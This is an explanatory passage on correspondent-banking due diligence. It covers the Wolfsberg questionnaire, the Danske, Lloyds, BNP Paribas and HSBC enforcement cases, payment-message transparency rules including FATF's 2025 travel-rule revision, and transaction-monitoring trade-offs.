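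### What a signature is worth

The Wolfsberg form is an attestation, a party's formal statement about its own controls on which another party relies. Until 2018 only a compliance executive signed it. The Wolfsberg Group's *CBDDQ Completion Guidance* (2018) explains that the business side now signs too, to acknowledge that it is accountable for the risks. The second signature makes it harder for the head of correspondent banking to blame compliance later, but both signatories work for the bank that wants the account.

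The case of Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, illustrates what false answers can achieve. In October 2013 its Estonian branch was seeking a dollar account at an American bank that prosecutors call U.S. Bank 3. The forms were U.S. Bank 3's own, but the questions resembled Wolfsberg's. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted as true, the branch's head of anti-money laundering falsely answered yes when asked whether the branch:

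- decided what extra checks its riskier customers needed
- had a process for identifying the customers on whose behalf it ran accounts
- assessed what transactions to expect from its customers

Another form described an automatic monitoring system that did not exist. U.S. Bank 3 relied on the answers and opened the account. By January 2016 about $3.8 billion had passed through it for the branch's customers from outside Estonia.

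When U.S. Bank 3 sent the same supplementary questionnaire again in late 2014, another employee repeated the false answers and added that internal auditors had rated the automatic system "satisfactory". Staff of a different American bank had learned more by visiting Estonia in 2008, when branch employees admitted that they had no automated monitoring but lied about other things. U.S. Bank 3 cancelled its own visit in 2014 after a reassuring meeting with Danske.

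Danske pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit $2 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*. The law firm WilmerHale (2023) points out that the plea rests on what Danske told its American banks, not on money laundering itself. Lying to a correspondent can therefore be a serious crime in the United States even if prosecutors never prove where the money came from.

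This has limits as a deterrent, because the penalty came years after the answers, while the branch would probably have lost its new account at once if it had answered honestly. Prosecutors also had internal documents showing that the compliance officer knew the truth. A signatory who was careless or misled by colleagues can still hold an "honest belief" that the answers are correct.

### Why a yes does not show that a control works

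A respondent can mislead a correspondent without stating anything false. Danske's Estonian branch told U.S. Bank 3 that it had approved policies for identifying the owners of its corporate customers. It did have written policies, but staff practice did not match them.

Many of the Wolfsberg questions have this weakness. The respondent gives the date it last tested its sanctions software, but not how many names the software missed. It states how often auditors examine its controls and whether it follows up on their criticisms, but not what they criticised. The questionnaire does not cover the results of the respondent's last inspection by a regulator, or how many suspicious activity reports it files.

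A correspondent can easily test some answers once the account is open. If a respondent claims to answer requests for information promptly and to put full details of the originator in every payment message, the correspondent can time the replies and check the messages. The 2022 principles recommend comparing a respondent's stated controls with how they work in practice, and FATF also expects correspondents to verify what respondents tell them.

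Testing what happens inside the respondent is much harder. The New York bank sees the payments the regional bank lets through, but not the alerts the regional bank's staff closed without reading. To learn about those, someone from the New York bank or an auditor acting for it has to visit and examine a sample of files.

Brazil's foreign exchange association, Abracam, has proposed that an independent auditing company validate local institutions' answers to the questionnaire. The Wolfsberg Group's *Applying the Wolfsberg Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire in Brazil* (2024) welcomed the idea. How much the validation would add depends on whether the auditors test the controls or only confirm that the policies exist, and on who chooses and pays them.

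### One answer for many correspondents

Banks also share their answers through registries, which are databases where a respondent stores its documents once and decides which correspondents may see them. According to UBS's *Registered yet*, registries address the problem that banks were collecting very similar data from large numbers of other banks "over and over again". More than 5,500 financial institutions use the registry run by the payment network Swift, according to Swift's *The KYC Registry*, and Swift has aligned the registry with the Wolfsberg form.

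Suppose a respondent has ten correspondents, and each sends its own form with 132 questions. The respondent has to write 1,320 answers. If all ten accept the Wolfsberg form and each adds 15 questions of its own, the total falls to 282.

However, a wrong answer now reaches all ten correspondents at once. They may appear to have reached the same view of the respondent independently, when they have all read the same document. Separate forms give a dishonest bank more chances to contradict itself, although correspondents notice a contradiction only if they compare the forms. A registry could help by keeping old versions, so that a correspondent could see when an answer changed and ask why.

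Two members of Swift's staff check each entry a bank submits. They can catch a missing page or an expired document, but they cannot tell from the entry whether the respondent's monitoring works. A correspondent that treats a registry entry as proof of working monitoring is wrongly assuming that someone has tested it.

### The criticism and the Group's reply

Denis O'Connor, in *The Wolfsberg Questionnaire*, an article for the trade journal *Money Laundering Bulletin*, welcomed the revised form as an advance but found "some glaring omissions". Practitioners Sayre (2018) interviewed for SanctionsAlert.com were more favourable, though the Dutch consultant Gert Demmink warned that compliance staff would have to analyse the answers and abandon the "checklist approach". Debra Geister, an American consultant, thought the main benefit was that a bank could fill in the form once and share it, and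 added that the form was not meant to be comprehensive.

The Wolfsberg Group largely agrees about the limits. In its 2018 guidance, it calls a completed questionnaire "the first, not the only, step" in assessing a respondent, and accepts that yes and no answers alone would not be enough. Its *CBDDQ/FCCQ FAQs V3.0* recommends using the form as the basis for a discussion between the two banks. Unlike the certificate about shell banks, the questionnaire gives a correspondent no legal protection, and the Group has never claimed that collecting it satisfies a regulator.

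The Wolfsberg Group's *CBDDQ Publication* (2018) argued for the form by predicting that a common standard would make checks cheaper and so discourage de-risking, in which banks drop whole countries or classes of customer to avoid risk instead of managing it. The Group also quotes a statement by FATF, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and two other international bodies that the form "will help to address the decline" in correspondent relationships. The Group gives no figures on costs or account closures to support these forecasts.

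The forecast about costs is plausible, at least for respondents, who no longer have to answer the same question repeatedly. A correspondent saves less, because it still has to read each form, follow up on doubtful answers and monitor the payments. It could save more by skipping the follow-up, but then it would be relying on the respondent's word.

The effect on account closures is more doubtful. A correspondent may still close a small respondent's account because it brings in too little money to cover the cost of monitoring. A standard form could make more difference if examiners agreed on how much follow-up it required.

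## Lloyds and BNP Paribas: removing the sender's name from payments

A correspondent has to screen every payment itself, whatever the respondent says about its controls, and it can do so only if the payment message contains the true names. For years, Lloyds TSB in Britain and BNP Paribas in France kept the names of customers in sanctioned countries out of their messages to New York. Both banks later accepted detailed accounts of how they did it.

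### What the travel rule requires

The travel rule requires a payment to carry information on its sender and recipient through every bank in the chain. FATF adopted its version in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, according to *The FATF's Revised Travel Rule*, an article by CGAP, a group that works on poor people's access to financial services.

The United States had a rule of its own by 1997. FinCEN's *Funds “Travel” Regulations* (2010) explains that it covers transfers of $3,000 or more. The first bank must include in its message:

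- the originator's name, address and account number
- the amount and the date
- the names of the originator's bank and the beneficiary's bank
- the beneficiary's name, address and account number, if the originator has supplied them

The middle bank must pass on whatever it receives from this list, but it has "no general duty to retrieve" what an earlier bank left out. The last bank must know who the beneficiary is, because the beneficiary is its customer. Under FATF's standard, it also needs a way to spot payments without full details of the originator. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Due diligence and transparency regarding cover payment messages* (2009) adds that the last bank may treat missing details as a sign that a payment is suspicious. In some cases, the last bank should consider ending its relationship with banks that fail to meet the standard.

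The US travel rule binds only institutions in the United States. When the boatyard pays $40,000 for its engine, the savings bank and the regional bank follow their own countries' versions of the rule. The New York bank is a middle bank, so if the regional bank leaves out the boatyard's name, the New York bank can forward the message unchanged and still comply with the US rule.

### How Lloyds edited its messages

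Lloyds held dollar accounts in London for the British offices of several Iranian banks, including Bank Melli and Bank Sepah. It sent their dollar payments to US correspondents rather than through its own branches in New York and Miami. To the correspondents in New York, Lloyds was the respondent and the Iranian banks were nested banks.

In 1995 the United States banned almost all trade with Iran, including financial services. US banks enforce such bans with screening programs called filters, which search payments for terms including the names of sanctioned countries. Until November 2008, an exemption called the U-turn let US banks handle an Iranian dollar payment if it only passed through the United States between two non-Iranian foreign banks. Lloyds justified removing senders' names by arguing that the filters delayed legitimate payments. But its staff also removed names from payments that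 ended at US banks, which the exemption did not cover, and prosecutors based their case on those.

The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2009) describes how the payments unit in Britain worked:

1. An employee took the payment out of the automatic system, which staff called "busting out", and printed the message.
2. The employee crossed out any reference to an Iranian bank or another sanctioned party on the printout. This included striking a line through Field 52, which identifies the bank where the payment began.
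3. A colleague typed the shortened version back into the system, and Lloyds sent it to the United States.

Some employees worked only on Iranian payments. An internal guide, the "Payment Services Aide Memoire", set out the procedure, and senior managers had approved the policy behind it.

The message that reached New York appeared to come from Lloyds. The filter checked the remaining text against the sanctions lists and found no match, since Lloyds was not on any list. The New York bank also stored the false version in its records. That gave the Manhattan district attorney a case under state law, which makes falsifying business records a crime.

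When the United States imposed sanctions on Sudan in 1997, Lloyds sought Sudanese customers. The bank reassured them that "we are used to handling these transactions in our dealings with the Iranians," according to its *Settlement Agreement* with the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs sanctions. Lloyds held accounts for four Sudanese banks and altered their payment messages one at a time, without a special team.

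The practice began in the mid-1990s and lasted until January 2007, but the sums in the agreement start only in 2002:

| Whose payments | Period | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian banks in Britain | 2002 to 2004 | $300 million |
| Sudanese banks | August 2002 to September 2007 | More than $20 million |
| A Libyan customer | August 2002 to April 2004 | $20 million |

The US Department of Justice's press release on the case, *Lloyds TSB Bank Plc Agrees to Forfeit $350 Million* (2009), places the falsification in Britain and Dubai. The Dubai branch sent only six such payments to US banks between January 2000 and October 2004, while the Tokyo branch, which the press release doesn't mention, sent 39 from February 2001.

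The Libyan payments show a gap in the travel rule. OFAC counted 3,542 of them between June 2003 and April 2004, worth about $9.4 million in total, an average of roughly $2,650. Many were probably below $3,000, and the US travel rule does not require any names for payments that small. Sanctions still apply to them, so New York banks had to stop prohibited payments even when the rule did not guarantee them a name.

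### When Lloyds told its customers to remove the names

In early 2002 some staff in the payments unit began to worry that they were breaking US law. Lloyds also had to consider FATF's new travel rule. The department that looked after the Iranian banks proposed that Lloyds stop deleting the banks' names and instead teach the banks to leave them out.

The change took effect in July 2002. Lloyds employees told the Iranian banks to type a dot or a hyphen in the field for the originating bank, because the Lloyds system would have filled in the name automatically if the field were empty. At least one employee gave this advice by telephone to keep it secret. The trick did not work for payments by the Iranian banks' own customers, and Lloyds staff kept editing those by hand.

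New York banks gained nothing from this change. When the field contained a dot, Lloyds could now claim that it was passing on exactly what it had received, as the travel rule requires of a middle bank. The rule had given Lloyds a reason to shift the deletion to the bank before it in the payment chain.

The bank's executive committee decided in April 2003 to end the Iranian business, and Lloyds closed the last of the accounts in Britain a year later, but the Sudanese payments continued. No filter exposed any of this, and investigators came across the payments while examining the owners of an office building on Fifth Avenue, according to the district attorney's account reproduced in Iran Watch's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement with Britain's Lloyds Bank for Violations of Sanctions* (2009).

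In January 2009 Lloyds agreed to forfeit $350 million, half to the federal government and half to New York. Prosecutors filed a criminal charge but promised to recommend dropping it after two years if the bank cooperated. OFAC reached a separate $217 million settlement with Lloyds that December but treated the earlier payment as covering it, according to *U.S. Treasury Department Announces Settlement With Lloyds TSB Bank, PLC* (2009).

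### BNP Paribas and its satellite banks

BNP Paribas did far more of this business. In 1997, soon after the United States imposed its embargo on Sudan, the bank's Geneva subsidiary became the only European correspondent of a Sudanese government bank. The government bank told Sudan's main commercial banks to use the subsidiary too. By 2006, the subsidiary managed letters of credit covering about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports, according to the statement of facts that BNP Paribas signed with the Department of Justice.

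BNP Paribas's Geneva office often simply left the names out. Sudanese banks sent orders asking it to pay "without mentioning our name", and staff stamped many of these orders with a warning about the US embargo. Until 2004, the bank had a written policy that employees must never list Sudanese names in messages to American banks.

The more elaborate method relied on what Geneva staff called satellite banks. These were unrelated banks outside Sudan and the United States, and their business with Geneva was mostly moving dollars for Sudanese banks. A compliance officer in Geneva counted nine in 2005 and described them as Arab banks.

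Suppose a Sudanese bank wants to pay $200,000 to a machinery dealer in Turkey:

1. On Monday the Sudanese bank moves $200,000 from its account in Geneva to the satellite bank's account there. BNP Paribas keeps both accounts in its own books, so no message goes to New York.
2. On Wednesday the satellite bank orders its own US correspondent to pay the dealer $200,000. The message does not mention the Sudanese bank.

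The US bank sees a payment to a dealer in Turkey from a bank in an unsanctioned country. Nobody has to remove the Sudanese bank's name, because the message containing it never leaves Geneva. Dollars going to Sudan took the same route in reverse. The sender paid the satellite bank through New York, and the satellite bank passed the money on inside Geneva.

The Sudanese bank was nested behind the satellite bank's account at the US bank. In ordinary nesting, the regional bank sends the original sender's name to New York along with the money. Satellite banks were used because they left such names out. BNP Paribas admitted that the structure existed only to evade the embargo, and that its Geneva operation used it for thousands of payments worth billions of dollars.

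Geneva staff often asked the satellite banks to wait a day or two between the two steps so that nobody in the United States could connect them. The delay did little to hide the connection from the New York bank, which could not see the transfer in Geneva anyway. It would have hindered an investigator with both sets of records more, but the amounts still matched to the dollar.

The satellite banks' account applications, kept in the Geneva files, stated that the accounts were to make dollar transfers for Sudanese banks, so anyone with access to the files could have understood the scheme within minutes. The US correspondents did not have the files. Even today, US law would not specifically require them to ask a satellite bank with an ordinary licence whether it served Sudanese banks.

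### What the filters caught

The US filters worked when a payment message included a name they screened for. BNP Paribas also lent dollars to Cuban companies, and in February 2006 its back-office staff mistakenly included Cuban names in three payment messages. US filters blocked all three. BNP Paribas then removed the Cuban names, combined the payments into a single sum and sent it through an unrelated US bank. That bank had blocked one of the three original payments and did not know that the new one included the same money.

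BNP Paribas already used this unrelated bank for most of its Sudanese payments. After regulators criticised the controls at its own New York branch in 2004, senior managers decided to route payments for sanctioned countries elsewhere. According to a 2006 email, "the problem" had been "in some ways shifted onto" the other bank. A correspondent could therefore receive another bank's riskiest payments because that bank's own branch had become too careful to handle them, without being told the reason.

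Compliance officers in Geneva and Paris objected repeatedly. In September 2005, the Geneva officers arranged a meeting with senior executives to raise their concerns. One executive dismissed the concerns and asked that nobody take minutes. The Sudanese business ended only in June 2007, after OFAC had raised it with the bank's New York executives.

BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014. It agreed to forfeit $8.8336 billion and to pay a fine of $140 million, according to the US Department of Justice (2014), which brings the total to about $8.97 billion. The forfeiture equals the payments that the bank admitted making in knowing violation of the law:

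$6.4 billion (Sudan) + $1.747 billion (Cuba) + $0.687 billion (Iran) = $8.834 billion

The Sudanese figure covers only the last year of the business, from July 2006. Before then, employees could point to a lawyer's opinion from 2004 suggesting that the bank might avoid penalties if an unrelated US bank handled the payments. (The size of the penalty also worried other banks that served foreign respondents.)

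The satellite banks fared better. BNP Paribas did not hand over meaningful records from Geneva until May 2013, more than three years after prosecutors first contacted it, and much of the text was blacked out because of Swiss secrecy law. The Department of Justice said the delay had significantly affected its ability to charge the satellite banks and the individuals responsible.

### Cover payments

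BNP Paribas could also hide a customer without changing a word, by sending a cover payment. Suppose the boatyard buys its next engine from a dealer in Osaka who wants to be paid in dollars. The regional bank can arrange the payment like this:

1. It sends a message directly to the dealer's bank, telling it to pay the dealer $40,000 on behalf of the boatyard. SWIFT calls this type of message an MT 103.
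2. It sends a separate message to its correspondent in New York, telling it to pay $40,000 to the dealer's bank. This is the cover, and until 2009 it was an ordinary MT 202, a type of message that banks also use for payments of their own.

Banks have legitimate reasons to do this. The dealer's bank learns of the payment at once, despite the time difference with New York, and may credit the dealer before the dollars arrive. If a single message had to pass from bank to bank, the dealer might wait longer and pay more in fees.

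In a cover payment, the New York bank moved the money without learning who had sent it or who would receive it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision warned that the New York bank could not screen either name, and that some banks might choose cover payments for that reason. BNP Paribas did so, and one of its compliance officers reported in 2003 that its Geneva office routinely used them to keep sanctioned names out of US messages.

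In November 2009 SWIFT introduced a new message, the MT 202 COV, for covers that settle a customer's payment. The Wolfsberg Group and The Clearing House had started the effort behind it. The bank that sends one must copy in the details of the originator and beneficiary from the MT 103, and SWIFT rejects the message if a mandatory field is blank. The payment to Osaka shows the difference:

| What the New York bank can read | Ordinary MT 202 | MT 202 COV |
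|---|---|---|
| Sending bank | The regional bank | The regional bank |
| Receiving bank | The dealer's bank in Osaka | The dealer's bank in Osaka |
| Amount | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Originator | Nothing | The boatyard, with its address and account number |
| Beneficiary | Nothing | The engine dealer |
| Nested bank | Nothing | The savings bank, if the regional bank named it in the MT 103 |

The new message lets the New York bank screen the boatyard and the dealer against its lists. It still has no file on either, but it can look for odd patterns and reconsider its relationship with a respondent that keeps producing them.

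SWIFT's check rejects blank fields but accepts a field containing only a dot. The committee therefore asked middle banks to search their past messages for "manifestly meaningless" entries and question the banks that sent them. Such a search would have exposed the dots and hyphens of 2002. A bank could still send an ordinary MT 202 and pretend that the payment was its own. The committee left that check to supervisors, since the New York bank would see nothing unusual.

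### The 2025 revision

FATF's travel rule is now Recommendation 16, and in June 2025 FATF revised it. FATF (2025) gave countries until the end of 2030 to put the changes into effect. For cross-border payments above $1,000 or €1,000, the message will have to include:

- the originator's name, address and account number, and a date of birth if the originator is a person
- the beneficiary's name, account number, country and town
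- an official identifier for any company involved, if it has one

Mayer Brown's *FATF Revises AML Standards For Certain Funds Transfers* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that if the money comes from an account at another institution, the message must identify that institution and the account. Banks must not use account numbers that disguise the country where an account is held. Where possible, they should put the information in standard fields that software can read.

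The revision also defines a payment as beginning at the institution that takes the customer's instruction and ending at the one that holds the beneficiary's account or pays out the cash. That last institution must take steps to make sure the money has not gone to the wrong person. It can compare the name in the message with the name on the account, rely on its ongoing account monitoring, or use a service that checks the details before the payment is sent. The duties of intermediary banks do not change.

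National governments have to write all this into their own law. The US rules on bank records still start at $3,000, according to *Records Required To Be Maintained By Banks* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. In June 2026, FATF (2026) published draft guidance on applying the revised standard, with comments open until 21 August. It had planned to issue the guidance in late 2026.

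### A bank that lies

Most of these changes make it harder to leave information out. Software can reject a message without an address or a date of birth, and a clear list of required details makes an omission harder to excuse. Several BNP Paribas employees told investigators that they had left out Cuban names only to get the payments through smoothly and had not intended to evade US law. An employee who had typed a false name into a compulsory field would find that harder to claim.

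The revision helps guard against lies about the beneficiary if the last bank compares the name in the message with its own file on the account holder, which the bank that wrote the message cannot alter. But this check covers only the named account. If a sender pays a satellite bank that will pass the money to Sudan, the name and account match, so the check does not reveal the final destination.

Only the first bank has its own file on the originator. It must verify the originator's details, but it also writes the message, so a dishonest first bank would be verifying details it had falsified itself. Under the new standard, the clerks at Lloyds could have replaced the Iranian bank with an invented trading company with a London address. In the Sudanese example, the satellite bank could have entered itself as the originator.

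Company identifiers would make it riskier to invent some sender details, because the middle bank can look up the number and check whether it belongs to the company named in the message. But the standard requires a number only if the company has one, and a liar can claim that it doesn't or use a real company's number.

The definition of where a payment begins would help prosecutors, because under it Monday's transfer in Geneva and Wednesday's payment through New York appear to be parts of one payment that begins with the Sudanese bank's order. The satellite bank could no longer argue that it was the true originator, although Monday's transfer would still not be visible in New York.

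A company's real name on a payment is useful even when the company's owner is hidden. From 2006 to 2012, BNP Paribas made payments for a company registered in Dubai that an Iranian group owned. In January 2012, the US branch of a German bank rejected one of these payments because its own research showed that the company was "controlled from Iran". The German bank was not required to keep a file on the company, and it could not have researched it if the payment had carried an invented name or none.

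A correspondent that suspects its respondent of lying can ask for the invoices behind a few random payments. A lying respondent would then have to forge documents as well as messages, and persuade more of its staff to take part. These checks do not require a file on every customer, and neither the old travel rule nor the new one prevents them.

### Objections over privacy and exclusion

Under the new standard, more banks receive more personal information. If the boatyard's owner pays an overseas hospital from a personal account, the owner's home address and date of birth may reach a bank in New York that the owner has never heard of. In its memorandum on the draft guidance, FATF (2026) describes the aims of privacy law and of the fight against money laundering as "mutually reinforcing", and devotes a chapter to how countries can meet both. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision argued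 in 2009 that sending customer data to carry out a payment should raise no special concern, as long as banks used it only for permitted purposes.

These answers are only partly convincing. Accurate records can protect customers from fraud and from being mistaken for someone on a sanctions list. But each additional bank that holds a customer's address can lose or misuse it, and the customer has no contract with the intermediary banks.

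FATF asked for comments on a design that might reduce the number of copies. A payment system would store the personal details, and the message would contain only a reference to them. This could be a good compromise if middle banks could still screen the names. Requesting access each time would slow payments, but automatic access would reduce the gain in privacy.

Exclusion is the more serious worry for poor customers. Some people have no street address or birth certificate, and a bank that fears a penalty may turn them away. According to CGAP, FATF says in the revised standard that it does not intend to harm financial inclusion, but CGAP still questions how the standard will affect vulnerable people in practice. As concessions, FATF accepts a year of birth if the full date isn't available and lets countries require less information for payments of up to $1,000.

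This concession would help a worker in Auckland who sends $300 home every month, because the message would need only names and account numbers, or a reference number if there is no account. The bank would not have to verify these details unless it suspected a crime. Someone sending $1,500 for a funeral would need to provide the full set of details. FATF permits the lower requirements but does not impose them, so each country decides whether to adopt them. FATF seems unsure how well the full requirements will work, as it asked banks how feasible it is to verify a customer's address.

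The Wolfsberg Group's *Wolfsberg Response to FATF R.16 Consultation* (2026) asked FATF to let countries phase in the changes, because some payment systems still use message formats that cannot hold the extra data. It also welcomed the draft's warning that demanding more than the standard requires could shut people out of the financial system without making controls more effective.

The Group also feared that the guidance would bring back the know-your-customer's-customer problem through virtual account numbers. A company can give each of its clients such a number, which looks like an ordinary account number, but all the money goes into the company's own account. Under the draft, the bank that issues the numbers should identify the people who use them. The Wolfsberg Group wants a footnote explaining that the bank need only collect their names from the company, not check them. Banks would then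 know what to collect, but they would depend on the company to supply accurate names.

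## HSBC's US bank: payments that were never monitored

Even a payment message with true names doesn't show whether the payment is normal for the customer. Correspondents therefore also monitor payments by searching a respondent's account for any that look out of place. From 2006 to 2009, HSBC's US bank set its monitoring software to skip most of its payments. Between 2006 and 2010, drug traffickers and others laundered at least $881 million through the bank.

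### What a correspondent looks for

Monitoring starts with a record of what the correspondent expects. FATF wants a correspondent to learn what types of customer a respondent will serve through the account, and the number and size of the payments it will send. Software then compares the actual payments with this profile and produces an alert when they don't fit.

Suppose the regional bank in the boatyard example has told its New York correspondent to expect about 1,000 payments a month, worth $50 million in total, mostly for machinery, food and fuel. These changes might set off alerts:

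| What changes | Example | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | The monthly total jumps from $50 million to $80 million | A customer bought a ship |
| Country | Payments go to a country where the regional bank said it had no business | An importer found a cheaper supplier |
| Counterparty | Forty unrelated companies start paying the same electronics exporter | The exporter has hired a good salesperson |
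| Round sums | A company sends exactly $50,000 every few days | It is paying for a building in instalments |
| Rapid pass-through | $300,000 arrives for a trading company and leaves the same afternoon | The company is a broker and pays its supplier when the buyer pays |

The FFIEC also suggests following up on payments for products outside the respondent's usual market. Most unusual payments have an innocent explanation, so an employee has to review each alert and may send the respondent a request for information. FATF says a correspondent should consider whether the respondent has left earlier requests unanswered when deciding how closely to monitor it. After finding an unusual payment, the correspondent should also check that its controls would detect similar ones.

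Some patterns are suspicious even to a bank that knows nothing about the people involved. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2012) describes traveller's cheques that HSBC's American bank cleared for a Japanese respondent. Several people had bought more than $290 million of these cheques at a Russian bank over several years. The cheques had consecutive numbers and the same illegible signature, and were payable to about 30 customers of the Japanese bank. The American bank received them in batches worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, but had no adequate system for detecting suspicious cheques until November 2008.

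### Signs of undisclosed nested banks

Monitoring can also reveal that a respondent is passing its access on to other banks. Besides unexpected countries and volumes, a correspondent can look for:

- another bank's name in the field for the institution where the payment began
- originators with addresses in places where the respondent has no branches
- money transmitters or currency dealers that appear again and again as originators
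- a jump in payments soon after another bank in the region loses its own correspondent account
- vague entries in place of a name, such as "one of my customers", an example that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision gives of a meaningless field

None of these proves nesting. An originator with a foreign address may simply be a customer who has moved abroad.

A respondent that wants to hide its nested banks can also remove most of these signs by entering itself as the originator, leaving the correspondent with only the payment volume to check. If the boatyard's savings bank sends 500 payments a year and the regional bank sends 12,000, the savings bank adds about 4%, which could easily look like ordinary growth. Volume is a useful sign only if the nested banks are large or numerous.

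### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a correspondent handles a million payments, which takes an average CHIPS participant about three months, and 100 of them are illicit. Its software catches 80% of the illicit payments and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

100 × 80% = 80 true alerts

999,900 × 1% = 9,999 false alerts

Only one alert in 126 flags an illicit payment, even though the software correctly clears 99% of legitimate payments. The account has so many legitimate payments that even this small error rate produces far more false alerts than there are illicit payments. The software also misses another 20 illicit payments.

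If each alert takes 15 minutes to review, the bank needs about 2,500 hours of work, or five to six people for three months. It can reduce the work by raising its thresholds, so that only larger or stranger payments set off alerts, but it will then miss more crime. The percentages in this table are invented to show the trade-off:

| Setting | Illicit payments caught | False alerts | Hours of review | Hours per illicit payment caught |
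|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low thresholds: catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 12,500 | 132 |
| Medium thresholds: catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 2,500 | 31 |
| High thresholds: catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 260 | 5 |

Lowering the thresholds from medium to low catches 15 more illicit payments but takes 10,000 more hours, or about 670 hours per payment, which few banks would pay for. A bank that is short of staff will be tempted to set high thresholds, and it will have no record of the payments it missed. Its costs will fall, and its reviewers will seem more productive because a larger share of their alerts will turn out to be true.

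The calculation slightly understates what reviewers can catch, because criminals seldom send just one payment and a reviewer who recognises one can search for others by the same sender. But this works only if the reviewer reads the alert properly, which is hard just after closing 125 false ones.

### A respondent in the same group

HSBC bought Bital, Mexico's fifth-largest bank, in 2002 and later renamed it HSBC Mexico. HSBC's head of compliance acknowledged at the time that Bital had "no recognizable compliance or money laundering function". HSBC Mexico held a correspondent account at HSBC Bank USA. US law required HSBC Bank USA to check HSBC Mexico as it would any other respondent, even though both banks belonged to the same group.

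According to the statement of facts that HSBC agreed with the Department of Justice in December 2012, HSBC Bank USA had a written policy of doing no due diligence on its affiliates, the other banks in the group, and followed it from at least 2006 to 2010. FinCEN found that HSBC Bank USA therefore could not tell whether the activity in those affiliates' accounts was what it should have expected.

HSBC Mexico's customers included *casas de cambio*, Mexican currency dealers that also send money abroad. The dealers could reach the dollar system through HSBC Mexico's account, much as nested banks do. FinCEN concluded that a significant number of foreign financial institutions had gained indirect access through HSBC's banks without proper safeguards, and that some of these institutions were involved in moving drug money.

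HSBC Mexico had reported its problems to the group's head office in London. Senior executives there knew the problems involved dollar accounts but did not explain the danger to their US colleagues. The top compliance officer for HSBC's North American business learned the full story only in 2010, because of the US investigation. When she asked why nobody had told her, the group's head of compliance replied that HSBC does not "air the dirty linen of one affiliate with another".

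Requests for information might not have helped much either, since HSBC Mexico often had little to send, and this made the US bank's own monitoring even more important. In January 2006, HSBC Mexico's auditors examined dollar accounts that it booked in the Cayman Islands but ran from its Mexican branches. More than half of the accounts they checked lacked proper customer information, and 15% had no customer documents at all. HSBC Mexico did nothing for two years, while the number of such accounts grew from about 1,500 to 35,000.

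### The transfers that the software skipped

HSBC Bank USA used a program called CAMP to monitor wire transfers, which are electronic payments between banks. CAMP flagged transfers for review based mainly on their size and the customer's type and location. The bank rated each customer as standard, medium, cautionary or high risk, depending largely on the customer's country.

From 2006 to 2009, the bank knowingly set its monitoring program to ignore transfers by customers in countries it rated standard or medium risk, unless it considered the customer high risk for another reason. In those four years it processed more than 100 million transfers worth over $300 trillion, of which more than $200 trillion was not automatically monitored.

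HSBC Bank USA gave Mexico a standard risk rating, the lowest of the four. In March 2000, the US State Department had named Mexico a primary concern for money laundering, and from 2002 it reported that the drug trade was the main source of the money laundered through Mexico's financial system. In April 2008, HSBC staff learned of a federal investigation into the American bank Wachovia over its accounts for *casas de cambio*. The bank kept Mexico at standard until May 2009, then raised it straight to high. By then CAMP had skipped more than 316,000 transfers from HSBC Mexico, worth over $670 billion.

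The ratings also affected existing alerts. In 2008, according to FinCEN, HSBC Bank USA changed another country's rating from cautionary to medium and cleared more than 4,000 pending alerts without investigating them. When staff later reviewed thousands of cleared or overdue alerts, they filed hundreds of suspicious activity reports on transactions worth billions of dollars. The reports came more than a year after the transactions.

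### Cash from the drug trade

Much of the laundering used a scheme called the Black Market Peso Exchange. Colombian drug cartels earned dollars in the United States but needed pesos at home. The Department of Justice describes how middlemen called peso brokers made the exchange:

1. The cartels smuggled dollar notes from the United States into Mexico, where they thought the rules on large cash deposits were looser.
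2. A peso broker bought the dollars at a discount, paying with pesos that belonged to Colombian businesses.
3. The cash went into accounts at HSBC Mexico.
4. The broker wired the dollars from those accounts to exporters in New York and elsewhere in the United States, to pay for goods that the Colombian businesses wanted.
5. The exporters shipped the goods to Colombia.

The cartels now had pesos, and the businesses had cheap dollars for buying imports. Many of the wires passed through HSBC Mexico's account in New York. Each would have looked to a correspondent like an ordinary payment for goods.

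The cash was easier to notice, because traffickers deposited hundreds of thousands of dollars a day at HSBC Mexico's branches, in boxes they had designed to fit the teller windows. Assistant attorney general Lanny Breuer told a press conference that the traffickers "didn't have to try very hard".

HSBC Mexico sold its spare dollar notes to HSBC Bank USA, which ran the world's largest business in physical currency. This business had no monitoring software. One compliance officer, sometimes two, reviewed the transactions of 500 to 600 customers by hand. In April 2006 FinCEN warned banks about drug cash that smugglers took to Mexico and banks then returned to the United States. The warning went to all staff who handled Mexican notes. In July the business stopped its monthly checks on other HSBC banks, keeping only quarterly and occasional ones. By the end of 2008, it had bought more than $9.4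 billion in notes from HSBC Mexico.

In November 2007, Mexico's central bank asked HSBC Mexico why it was sending so many more dollars to the United States than its market share would suggest. HSBC Bank USA could have asked the same question without seeing any customer files, because it was buying about $7 billion in dollar notes from Mexico each year, and nearly half came from HSBC Mexico, the country's fifth-largest bank.

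Only HSBC Mexico could see who was bringing in the cash. When it investigated, it found that 312 customers had made about a third of its dollar cash deposits in January 2008. It still shipped $4.1 billion in dollar notes that year, more than in any previous year. It stopped taking dollar cash at its branches only after Mexico's bank regulator spoke to the HSBC group's chief executive in November 2008.

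### Four reviewers and a $1.9 billion settlement

Even with most transfers exempt from monitoring, HSBC Bank USA couldn't keep up with its alerts. In early 2008, four employees reviewed 13,000 to 15,000 wire transfer alerts a month. If they worked eight hours a day, 20 days a month, and did nothing else, they had less than three minutes for each alert. At 15 minutes an alert, the bank would have needed more than 20 people.

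The shortage was deliberate. In 2007 senior executives froze hiring in the anti-money-laundering department to cut costs. The department's director left that year, and the bank gave the job to its head of compliance, who kept all her other duties. Some employees stopped asking for more staff because managers discouraged it.

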